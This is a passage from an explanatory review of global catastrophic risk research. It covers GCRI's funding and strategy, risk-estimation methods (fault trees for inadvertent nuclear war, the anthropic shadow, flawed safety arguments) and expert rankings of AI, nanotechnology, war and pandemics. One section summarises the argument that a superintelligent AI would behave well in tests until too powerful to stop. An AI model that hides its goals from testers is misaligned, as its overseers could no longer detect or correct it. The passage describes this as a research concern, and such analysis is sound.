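Baum accepted the argument that the size of the future makes catastrophes especially important. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015), he asked how often anyone needs to use it. Many people are not persuaded by it. One study he cites found that people discounted lives saved in 20 years' time by 25 per cent a year, and lives saved in 100 years' time by 8 per cent a year. At those rates, saving one life today is worth as much as saving about 87 in 20 years or 2,200 in a century, and lives millions of years away would count for almost nothing.

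He proposed two other arguments to persuade people. The first is that almost all the catastrophes on his list could happen soon, so preventing them also protects people now alive. The second is that many precautions have other benefits. Insulating buildings saves money as well as reducing emissions, and better public health services help with ordinary outbreaks as well as the worst pandemics. Baum had similarly told GiveWell that governments would more readily prepare for a global disaster if the same measures protected people from hurricanes and droughts.

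Baum concluded that people could reduce a large part of the total risk, "probably a large majority", without mentioning the far future. He reached this judgement by going through the categories of risk one by one. He did not calculate how much each action would achieve, but listed such calculations among the priorities for later research.

The strategy could steer effort away from the worst cases. Precautions that also help with common, survivable disasters are the easiest to win support for, but they may do little against a danger that could kill everyone. For instance, Baum and Barrett suggested bringing up superintelligence in debates about jobs lost to automation. This might attract politicians' attention, but retraining workers would not make a superintelligent machine safer.

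Baum partly concedes the point in his paper. He lists demanding measures that might make sense only for the sake of the far future, including giving up a dangerous technology, permanently blockading islands against disease, and building refuges that can function without help from the surface. He would begin with less demanding measures and appeal to the far future if they were not enough. He also warned against designing ideal policies that nobody adopts. Economists had spent decades calculating the best carbon tax, while most of the world had no carbon tax.

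This order is reasonable for someone trying to influence a reluctant government. It is less convincing for a donor who already cares about the far future, because they could pay for the neglected, expensive measures directly.

### Small grants, mostly for AI

GCRI remained much smaller than the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and MIRI in California, whose annual budgets GiveWell (2014) put at about $1.1 million each. In 2015 Baum was GCRI's only full-time employee, and he said that funding of up to about $1 million a year would suit the integrated assessment well. The table shows some of the grants in Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), which lists only major items.

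| Date | Source | Amount | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens | $8,400 | None |
| 2013–14 | US Department of Homeland Security | $50,000 | Catastrophic risks from new technologies |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | Safe development of superintelligence |
| 2018 and 2019 | Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation | $250,000 each year | AI |
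| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $257,000 in two grants | None |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn, through the same fund | $53,000 | None |

GCRI's best year on the full list was 2021, when it received $457,000 in grants, less than half of what Baum had hoped for. The list includes about $1.8 million for GCRI, of which about $1.1 million was specifically for work on AI. Baum had complained in 2015 that most large funders supported only one risk at a time. GCRI did much of its work on the subject that donors would pay for, as the Oxford institute had during its years of research on human enhancement.

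GCRI had five team members at its peak in 2021 and 2022. In late 2024 Barrett left to join the Department of Homeland Security, leaving Baum as the only member of the core team. Barrett stayed on as an adviser. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum disclosed that they had considered disbanding. He blamed an environment that favored work on single risks, but took full responsibility for the institute's small size and said it could have done many things differently.

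### Second thoughts about expert advice

Baum has kept the institute going. It opened a new website in May 2025 and a video channel that October. In March 2026 it published a symposium on world peace, and in August a report by Baum and four co-authors on how armed forces affect catastrophic risk, from starting wars to helping after disasters. Baum also writes about AI. He considers an imminent AI takeover unlikely but finds the uncertainty worrying. A yearly advising programme has helped more than 300 students and professionals over seven years, according to Baum's *Bio*.

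Baum's main subject in 2026 is democracy in the United States, and it has led him to question part of GCRI's original approach. He wrote in July that he and other experts had mostly given politically neutral advice straight to officials, a practice that "cuts ordinary citizens out of the policy process" (Baum, 2026). It also left nobody organised to resist when officials made bad decisions. He now wants experts to help citizens campaign, and cites the American nuclear arms control movement of the 1980s as a success. He admits that campaigns can also do harm, and thinks the campaign against nuclear power did. In 2018 he and Barrett already wanted to consult citizens, among others, but he then mainly described meetings with diplomats, activists and think tanks.

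## How did they study disasters that had never happened?

Baum wanted more careful estimates of probability than earlier authors had given, but they probably couldn't have done much better with ordinary methods. The usual way to estimate a risk is to count past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, and there are no past human extinctions to count. Researchers in Oxford and New York instead sorted the risks into types, asked how often safety arguments turn out to be wrong, examined how survival distorts the historical record, and broke one possible war into smaller events, some of which have happened.

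### Sorting the risks

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, according to their outcome for humanity. He listed examples of each and included "something unforeseen" in all four lists, because he thought it foolish to assume that anyone had imagined every serious danger.

Such a list can be the start of an estimate. In what Bostrom called the direct method, an analyst gives each disaster a probability, adds the probabilities together and subtracts the total from one to get humanity's chance of success. This works only if each figure is the chance that this particular disaster is the one that drives humanity extinct, so that no outcome is counted twice. If two disasters are independent and each has a 30 per cent chance of happening, the chance of escaping both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, but the subtraction gives 40 per cent.

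Sorting by outcome also puts a single danger in several categories. Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence both as a bang, if it killed everyone, and as a shriek, if it built a world with little of value in it. A nuclear war could be a bang or a crunch, depending on whether anyone survived. The scheme is useful for deciding what counts as an existential disaster, but less useful for deciding which technology to regulate.

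In their 2008 book, Bostrom and Cirkovic sorted the risks by cause instead, with three chapters on nature, five on unintended consequences and five on hostile acts. This probably suited a book by specialists, who mostly study one kind of cause. The editors also drew a grid of scope and intensity, and extended it at both ends to include harms too small to notice, such as 0.001 °C of global warming, and "hellish" outcomes worse than death.

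Some risks don't fit neatly under one of the three causes. Baum found the division helpful but fuzzy, because people can reduce some natural risks and a disaster can combine intended and unintended acts. The book put pandemics under unintended consequences, although most of the plagues in that chapter arose naturally, and it discussed biological attacks in another part. It put nuclear war under hostile acts, although a false alarm could start one. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) later used an intermediate class for risks, such as new diseases and runaway global warming, that depend on complex interactions between people and their environment.

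A deeper objection is that a disaster may have no single cause. *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, a paper in the journal *Futures*, proposes describing each scenario by the critical systems it damages, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the failures of prevention and mitigation that allow it. For example, if nobody deflects an asteroid, dust from the impact could spread through the upper atmosphere and make harvests fail. This scheme would group the impact with nuclear war, which could ruin harvests in the same way, although the 2008 book put the two in separate parts.

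These schemes help people notice what they have left out and which precautions might work against several dangers, but none of them produces a probability.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a new particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists considered this practically impossible. Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a detailed analysis of the danger, said at that summer's conference in Oxford that the probability was less than 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one), according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

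Three members of Bostrom's institute did not think anyone could be that certain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The disaster can happen while the argument is sound or while it is flawed, but not both, so the two probabilities add up:

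P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument looks very solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong the chance of disaster is still only one in a thousand. Then:

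P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change if the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰ or zero. For more ordinary risks, the correction makes almost no difference. It would raise an estimate of 10 per cent to about 10.001 per cent.

Flawed arguments are fairly common. One analysis of medical journals, cited by Ord and colleagues, estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding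 or copying.

Ord and colleagues distinguished three places where an argument can fail:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which keeps the planet warm.
- **Model.** The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the physics but left out the behaviour of one ingredient, and the bomb yielded 15. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
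- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The chance that the whole argument holds is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculation is correct. Long arguments are therefore more likely to fail. The safety case for an earlier American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, relied on a paper that put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the published risk.

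Even if the argument contains an error, however, disaster may not follow. The method is weakest in estimating P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what this probability is for the Large Hadron Collider. The table varies only this probability and keeps the other figures from the worked example.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
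|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

The total varies by a factor of 100,000, depending on a number that is close to a guess. Ord and colleagues tried to get around this by working backwards. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and 6.5 billion people were at risk, the chance of disaster must not exceed about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody should assume the chance was that low without a further argument, and called for more analysis before the collider ran.

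They also praised Mangano's analysis for using more than one line of reasoning. Mangano argued that black holes would quickly evaporate, that any stable ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge in the way the dangerous scenario required, and that cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars if such black holes could grow quickly. If each of the three arguments had a 1 per cent chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. In practice, one mistaken theory might undermine more than one of them. The accelerator began operating in late 2009 without causing a disaster, but this is little evidence of who was right, because a one in a million risk would almost always have the same result.

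Several objections are easier to answer. Doubt about an argument could in principle lower a probability as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion. The formula also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that its correction is mistaken, the remaining 10 per cent chance that it is right would raise a one in a billion estimate to about one in ten million.

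Another worry is that the method might forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. This answers the pencil case, but people can disagree about which disaster scenarios are plausible enough to count. Philosophers discuss the same problem as "Pascal's mugging", in which someone makes a tiny probability seem important by claiming enormous stakes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection in the case of AI and sets it aside, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

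### What survivors cannot see

The safety case for the accelerators used another argument about cosmic rays. They have struck the Earth and Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any machine could produce, and both are still there. But even if such collisions often destroyed planets, all observers would find that their own planet had survived, because nobody would be left on the others.

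Ćirković and colleagues called the resulting gap in the record an "anthropic shadow". Anthropic reasoning takes into account that observers exist only where conditions have allowed them to. Their example is a huge volcanic eruption, like that of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced the human population to about 1,000. Suppose an eruption of this size has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years and, if it happens, a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone.

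Now imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth. On 500 of them, the eruption never happens. It happens on the other 500, kills everyone on 450 and leaves survivors on 50. That leaves 550 planets with someone to study the rocks, and on only 50 of these will geologists find an eruption. They will see one in about 9 per cent of histories, although the true figure is 50 per cent. If P is the probability of the disaster and Q the probability of surviving it, the general formula is:

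P(disaster|survival) = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.091

Dividing the true probability by this figure gives the factor by which survivors would underestimate the danger:

(1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q = 0.55 ÷ 0.1 = 5.5

With the same chance of survival, the factor grows as the eruption becomes less likely, approaching ten. If nobody could survive, the factor becomes infinite, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that past records should then give people no confidence.

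They list asteroid and comet impacts, super-eruptions, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares as risks that the shadow could hide. The effect matters only if the disaster could have killed our species or its ancestors, its frequency is quite uncertain, and scientists estimate that frequency mainly from evidence on Earth. A collision with a passing black hole does not meet the last condition, because astronomers can estimate how common black holes are from observations of the rest of the galaxy.

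As a possible illustration, the paper plots the size of known impact craters against their age. Large, recent craters are missing, as the theory predicts, but this is weak evidence for the effect because large impacts are rare anyway. If one happened every 100 million years on average, the chance of finding one in the last million years would be only about 1 per cent, even without a shadow.

In 2005, five years after the American accelerator started running, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found the gap in the cosmic-ray argument and filled it with evidence about when planets form. If something regularly destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before many disasters had happened. The Earth formed relatively late, so such disasters must be rare. They put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

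Ord and colleagues rightly cite this as a proven flaw in an important safety argument. Experts had missed the mistake for years, but correcting it did not make the accelerator look more dangerous. The new limit was lower than the two in a billion that the earlier paper had calculated for one kind of disaster.

Philosophers disagree about whether survivors should correct their estimates. Suppose a planet is equally likely to be safe or to be one of the hazardous planets in the example, and its inhabitants find no trace of an eruption. Out of 1,000 planets of each kind, all the safe ones and 500 of the hazardous ones would have inhabitants who find no trace. Someone who counts all 1,500 concludes that the chance of being on a hazardous planet is one in three. An outsider who watched one planet from a safe distance and saw no eruption would reach the same figure, so the inhabitants have nothing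 to correct.

Other people think their own existence is no evidence about which kind of planet they live on, so they compare only inhabited planets. All the safe ones have a clean record, as do 500 of the 550 hazardous ones, or 91 per cent. The shadow matters a great deal on this view, because a clean record lowers the chance of being on a hazardous planet only from 50 to about 48 per cent.

Ćirković and colleagues do not settle this dispute. Their second model, which covers a series of possible disasters, in effect uses the first way of counting. A survivor who has seen two disasters in four periods would estimate the same frequency as an outsider. The 1,000-planet example correctly describes what survivors see, but it doesn't prove that a survivor who reasons carefully will underestimate the danger. On the first way of counting, even the original cosmic-ray argument would be some evidence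 of safety.

The same disagreement affects the doomsday argument, which Leslie had helped popularise. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that the eventual total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you think of yourself as a random person from everyone who will ever live, you are a thousand times more likely to be among the first 100 billion with the smaller total. If you began by thinking the two totals equally likely, you should then be about 99.9 per cent sure that humanity will end relatively soon. But if your existence is itself evidence for a larger population, it favours the larger total by the same factor of a thousand, and the two effects cancel out.

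In 2002, Bostrom thought the doomsday argument might be sound in theory but that applying it to humanity's actual situation would be a mistake. The argument also depends on who belongs to the group from which you are a random sample. He was more willing to use the absence of any sign of alien civilisations as evidence. Some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely unlikely, and nobody knows whether humanity has already passed it. He therefore thought finding independent life on another planet would be bad news, since it would suggest that the early steps are easy and the difficult one is still ahead.

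### Breaking a war into parts

The New York institute preferred methods from engineering. Engineers can't wait for many nuclear power stations to melt down before they assess the risk, so they work out which combinations of smaller failures would cause a meltdown and estimate how often each failure occurs. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman, the Stanford engineer who had spoken about deterrence at the 2008 seminar in California, recommends this approach for nuclear war. He argues that it can be used to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened and to find paths to war that people had overlooked, but he warns that it is difficult to transfer from engineering to nuclear deterrence.

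*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) applied it to inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. In an inadvertent war, one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counter-attack. The model leaves out deliberate first strikes and unauthorized launches.

The central tool is a fault tree, a diagram with the disaster at the top and its possible causes below. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins events that can each produce the same result, so the analyst adds their frequencies.

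In the American warning system, the first suspicious signal from a satellite or radar leads to a Missile Display Conference, where operators investigate it. If a second kind of sensor confirms the signal, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they have high confidence in the warning, they call a Missile Attack Conference, and the president decides whether to launch. The model assumes that the Russian system works in much the same way. Leaders might have up to half an hour to decide if the missile was launched from land, but almost no time if it came from a nearby submarine.

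In one branch of the tree, a serious false alarm must occur in calm times, reach the leaders, and lead them to launch. As an illustration, if there were one such alarm a year, one in 50 reached the leaders, and they had a one in three chance of launching, this branch would contribute 1 × 0.02 × 0.33, or about 0.7 per cent a year. Other branches cover false alarms during a crisis, when leaders might act on a warning from only one kind of sensor, and nuclear terrorism that looks like an attack by the other country.

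The actual inputs vary greatly in quality:

| Input | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Display conferences | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | The same records |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6 per cent a year, most likely 2 | Mainly the Cuban missile crisis |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
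| Chance of launching after a serious false alarm in calm times | Anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with low values more likely | The Norwegian rocket incident of 1995 |
| The same chance during a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100 per cent, all equally likely | No known case |

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing different values from these ranges each time. The average result was a 2 per cent chance of inadvertent war per year, and the median was 0.9 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results lay between 0.02 and 7 per cent, a 350-fold difference.

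They also tried assuming that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times. The average then fell to 1 per cent, so crises accounted for about half of the original estimate, even though the model's inputs implied that the two countries would spend only about half a day a year in crisis, on average. Calm times accounted for the rest because they last far longer, although the risk at any given moment is lower.

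The two figures for the chance of a launch have the least evidence behind them. The model treats the Norwegian rocket incident as one trial in which Russia did not launch, and a standard statistical formula then gives an average launch probability of one in three. For a crisis, there are no cases at all, and the formula gives an average of one in two. These estimates are high only because there is so little data, and real leaders might be much more reluctant to launch.

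When Barrett and colleagues assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms. With fewer past alarms as evidence, the model gave a lower probability that officers would stop the next one from reaching the leaders.

They acknowledged that their records of false alarms were about 30 years old and came only from the United States. They thought their figures for crises and nuclear terrorism were probably too high, but they had left out many other ways a war might start. They advised readers to focus on the ranges and general trends more than on any single number.

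As a check, they noted that no inadvertent war had happened in the 37 years their model covered. This is statistical grounds for rejecting an average risk above about 8 per cent a year, but it is weak evidence against a constant risk of 2 per cent, which would still have left a 47 per cent chance of no such war in that time. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow would trust the check even less, since a large enough war might have left nobody to carry it out. Hellman had separately estimated the risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1 per cent a year. This is close to the model's median, but the agreement gives little reassurance because they used his figures for the chance of a crisis and modelled only one kind of war.

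The model is more useful for comparing precautions. The table gives the median yearly risk under two proposals.

| Proposal | No change | One country acts | Both countries act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Lower the alert level half of the time | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

If the chance of a launch is a tenth of the model's figure, all the results will be too high, but moving the submarines may still cut the risk by a similar proportion. The submarine result is more informative because it shows how much a few extra minutes could matter. The result for lower alert levels follows almost directly from the model's assumption that a false alarm at a lowered alert level never leads to a launch. Barrett and colleagues also cautioned that someone should first examine the effects of both proposals on other dangers, including deliberate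 war.

The research organisation RAND continued this work in a report that used simple fault trees to describe three routes to an inadvertent war. RAND observed that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) extended the institute's approach to nuclear war more generally.

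### What the methods can support

A fault tree is the best of these methods for choosing between precautions, as long as the analyst knows how the system works and has records of at least some of its failures. Nuclear warning systems barely meet that condition. Molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence did not meet it in the 2000s because nobody had built either, so a fault tree for them would have been almost entirely guesses.

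The formula for flawed arguments applies to any risk that experts have called negligible. It gives good reason to distrust a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ and ask for independent checks, but it can't show that the true risk is one in a million, because that depends on the least certain number in the calculation. The anthropic shadow has a much narrower use, as a warning about natural disasters that scientists know mainly from the Earth's past, and even there researchers have no agreed way to correct for it. Classifying disasters can reveal a neglected danger or a precaution that would help against several of them, but it doesn't indicate how likely any of them is.

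Researchers could not use these methods to rank war, pandemics and hostile AI on one scale. To do that, they still had to ask people for their best guesses, as the organisers of the Oxford conference did in 2008.

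## Which risk did each group put first, and why?

Participants at the Oxford conference in July 2008 gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for the chance of human extinction before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, had asked them how likely various disasters were to kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. The table gives the medians.

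| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
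| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The ranking depends on the number of deaths. By the participants' median estimates, a natural pandemic was six times as likely as AI to kill a million people. The two were equally likely to kill a billion, and nuclear war was twice as likely as either to do so. But AI was a hundred times as likely as a natural pandemic to kill everyone. The median for AI is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so the participants apparently thought that a machine able to kill a billion people would probably kill the rest as well. They expected nearly all pandemics to leave survivors.

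Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and advised readers to take it with a grain of salt. They did not say how many people answered. They left out blank responses, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. Carl Shulman later told GiveWell that people who think catastrophic risks are large are more likely to publish estimates of them. Such people are probably also more likely to attend a four-day conference on catastrophes, as the survey's participants had chosen to do.

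The questionnaire favoured some dangers over others, with two questions about nanotechnology and none about climate change, asteroids or dictatorship. Several participants added totalitarian world government, climate disasters and resource shortages as significant risks, but nobody could compare these with the rest. The survey is therefore a useful record of what one unusual audience believed, but poor evidence of the actual risks.

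### The case for AI

The Singularity Institute set out its case in a short paper by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It begins by arguing that nobody could be confident that a machine as intelligent as a person would arrive within a few decades, because nobody knew how to build one, but that researchers' past failures did not show that it wouldn't.

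A machine that could do AI research as well as people could help improve itself. If software had been the main obstacle to building it, there might by then be enough spare hardware to run many copies very fast. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that progress might slow after the easiest improvements, but they still thought the machine could reach superintelligence before researchers and governments had worked out adequate safety measures.

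The third step is that such a machine would probably be dangerous unless someone had carefully designed its goals. As in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, it would harm people because it competed with them for resources, not because it hated them. It would also have a reason to behave well until it was too powerful to stop, so good behaviour in early tests would prove little. Finally, Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce because AI's benefits and competitive advantages would be so great. They concluded that researchers should learn how to build a machine whose goals would stay good as it improved itself.

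This explains why AI might be dangerous, but not why it should come before nanotechnology. In his chapter for the 2008 volume, Yudkowsky had argued that a Friendly AI could help people control nanotechnology, whereas people who survived nanotechnology would still have to deal with AI. He added that the tiny, powerful computers nanotechnology could produce would make AI easier to build but no safer.

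He also compared the remedies by how many people would have to cooperate. A ban on a dangerous technology might need everyone to obey it, and a political movement would need most people and several decades. But if the first superintelligence would determine what happened afterwards, one careful team might be enough. Yudkowsky thought raising $100 million for such a team would not be easy, but would be vastly easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

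A common objection is that too many things have to be true at once. If each of the four steps has an even chance of being right, and they are independent, the chance that all four are right is about 6 per cent. That would still put AI at the top of the extinction column, so the objection works only if at least one step is very unlikely.

Karnofsky had a better objection, that the institute's work might not help even if AI was extremely dangerous. He mainly argued that nobody could trust an untested theory of Friendliness and that an AI built as a tool would be safer. Some of the institute's supporters replied that competing teams would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly. Karnofsky answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to slow down to apply the institute's theory, and that security measures to stop them would be more useful.

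### The case for nanotechnology

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology were more worried about weapons that could not copy themselves than about "grey goo", the most famous fear about nanotechnology. Grey goo is a swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the living world. The Center gave this risk little weight, arguing in a statement published by Nanotechnology Now in December 2003 that such machines would be extremely difficult to design and would copy themselves inefficiently.

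Phoenix and Treder also thought that most of what people called nanotechnology was not very dangerous. Their chapter *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, in the 2008 volume, singled out molecular manufacturing, which they believed might pose "several risks of global scope and high probability". At the conference they expected it within a couple of decades. Small factories would then be able to make almost any product cheaply, including weapons much more powerful than existing ones.

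They feared that this would start an arms race. Newswise's *Massive Manufacturing*, an article that recommends one of Phoenix's reports, says this race would be much less stable than the nuclear one because countries could develop weapons more cheaply and quickly, and hide the work more easily. A government that could not tell what its rival was building might attack first. Reason reported that Phoenix suspected attack would be easier than defence, since there are more ways to destroy things than to protect them. Treder added that the factories would eliminate most jobs, and that a dictator might exploit the disorder.

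The argument's obvious weakness is its first premise, that someone can build the factories. The rest depends on it, and the Center could not point to a working prototype. In notes published by GiveWell (2014), Phoenix later said that existing nanotechnology was most likely not a catastrophic risk and that the more serious concerns were longer-term.

Even so, nanotechnology ranked at least as high as AI in the survey. The participants thought nanotechnology weapons were just as likely as AI to cause extinction, and at least twice as likely to kill a million or a billion people.

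### The case for dangers that already existed

Specialists in nuclear weapons did not have to argue that nuclear war was possible. At the conference, Joseph Cirincione said that the world had about 26,000 nuclear warheads, and that the United States and Russia each kept about 2,000 ready to launch within roughly 15 minutes. If the two countries fired most of their arsenals at each other, between 133 and 286 million of their people would die immediately. His abstract in *Lecture Abstracts* also estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would cause 31 million casualties, and that its smoke could damage harvests around the world.

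The specialists could also propose precise remedies. William Potter told officials at the workshop after the conference that the world had about 1,700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Terrorists would need this material for the simplest kind of bomb, but nearly all its civilian users could switch to less enriched uranium. Governments could remove much of the danger without giving up anything important. Potter also pointed out that most countries punished drunk driving more heavily than smuggling weapons-grade material.

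The case for worrying about biological dangers relied partly on current events and partly on forecasts. Scientists had recently reconstructed the influenza virus that killed 50 million people in 1918, and Ali Nouri warned that small groups were gaining access to similar techniques. According to Tickell's record, Bostrom called the risk of a biological attack moderate but likely to grow as machines for copying DNA became more common.

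Sir Crispin Tickell was more concerned about the environment. In his opening lecture he described population growth, degraded land, polluted water, climate change and the loss of other species as parts of one problem, which might become unsustainable within a few generations. Some people at the workshop complained that nobody had yet mentioned the mass extinction of species. One speaker expected rising seas to flood most of Bangladesh and drive much of its population into neighbouring countries.

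These speakers argued for the importance of their own subjects and did not claim to have compared them with all the others. Most also conceded points that weakened their case by Bostrom's criterion. The nuclear specialists accepted that neither nuclear war nor nuclear terrorism would make humanity extinct, and Dave Frame doubted that established science supported the claim that climate change threatens human existence.

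This is a serious objection for someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction. It is weaker for someone who wants to save as many lives as possible this century, or who thinks a severe nuclear war might permanently ruin civilisation. A remedy that would certainly reduce a lesser danger may also be a better investment than a speculative remedy for a greater one.

### The case for studying all of them

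In its early years the Future of Humanity Institute did not put any one risk first, partly because Bostrom thought the reaction to a disaster often does more harm than the disaster. He told officials that a government's overreaction to a terrorist attack could kill at least ten times as many people as the attack. Planning for such reactions, like storing food, would help with many kinds of disaster.

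Robin Hanson gave a more mathematical reason. Wars and earthquakes seem to follow a power law, in which the chance of more than *x* deaths falls in proportion to *x*⁻ᵃ. When *a* is less than one, deaths rise faster than the chances fall, so most of the expected harm comes from the very largest events. For instance, if wars ten times as deadly are only five times as rare, each tenfold increase in size doubles the expected number of deaths.

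Hanson concluded that anyone who worries about wars or earthquakes should worry especially about extreme ones. However, a pattern among past wars may not hold for wars that kill billions, because no war has been that large. Hanson also proposed refuges so that a few people might survive a disaster that killed almost everyone else.

Seth Baum also wanted to study the risks together, but he compared precautions rather than deciding which danger was worst. The best objection to both men's approach is that general precautions may do little against the greatest threat. Stored food, for example, would not help against a hostile superintelligence. If the Singularity Institute was right about AI, work on volcanoes was mostly wasted. In 2014 GiveWell had no strong view on whether it was more effective to work on particular risks or across all of them. By then Bostrom's institute had made AI its main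 subject.

### Why they disagreed

Much of the disagreement was about probability. Nobody could calculate the chance that molecular manufacturing was feasible or that a machine would rapidly improve itself, so people who had read the same arguments could reach very different conclusions.

They also disagreed about how much worse extinction is than a disaster that leaves survivors. The survey figures can show roughly how much this matters. If the smallest possible number of deaths is used for each column, and 6.7 billion for the world population in 2008, the expected deaths from a natural pandemic come to:

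(0.0005 × 6.7 billion) + (0.0495 × 1 billion) + (0.55 × 1 million) ≈ 53 million

The same calculation gives about 157 million deaths for nuclear war, 335 million for AI and 385 million for nanotechnology weapons. On this measure AI is only about six times as bad as a natural pandemic, not a hundred times. Wars of all kinds come first, with about 530 million deaths. These are very crude minimums, but they suggest that someone who counts only deaths this century could reasonably rank war first. Someone who also counts trillions of future people will care almost entirely about the extinction column.

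Even people who agreed on both points could disagree about where extra effort would help most. For example, a hypothetical grant could remove either a hundred-thousandth of the extinction risk from AI or a ten-thousandth of the risk from nuclear war. With the survey's figures of 5% for AI and 1% for nuclear war, spending the grant on AI would reduce total risk by five in ten million, while spending it on nuclear war would reduce total risk by twice as much.

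GiveWell (2010) thought AI carried enormous risks and regretted that many people laughed at the subject, but did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors. Some of the conference participants advised governments not to fund nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes to ensure the right people developed them first.

### Did the definitions decide the answer?

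In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge argue that the field's priorities depend on values that most people do not share. They call the dominant view the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to transhumanism, to a form of utilitarianism that adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and to the belief that effects on the far future often matter most.

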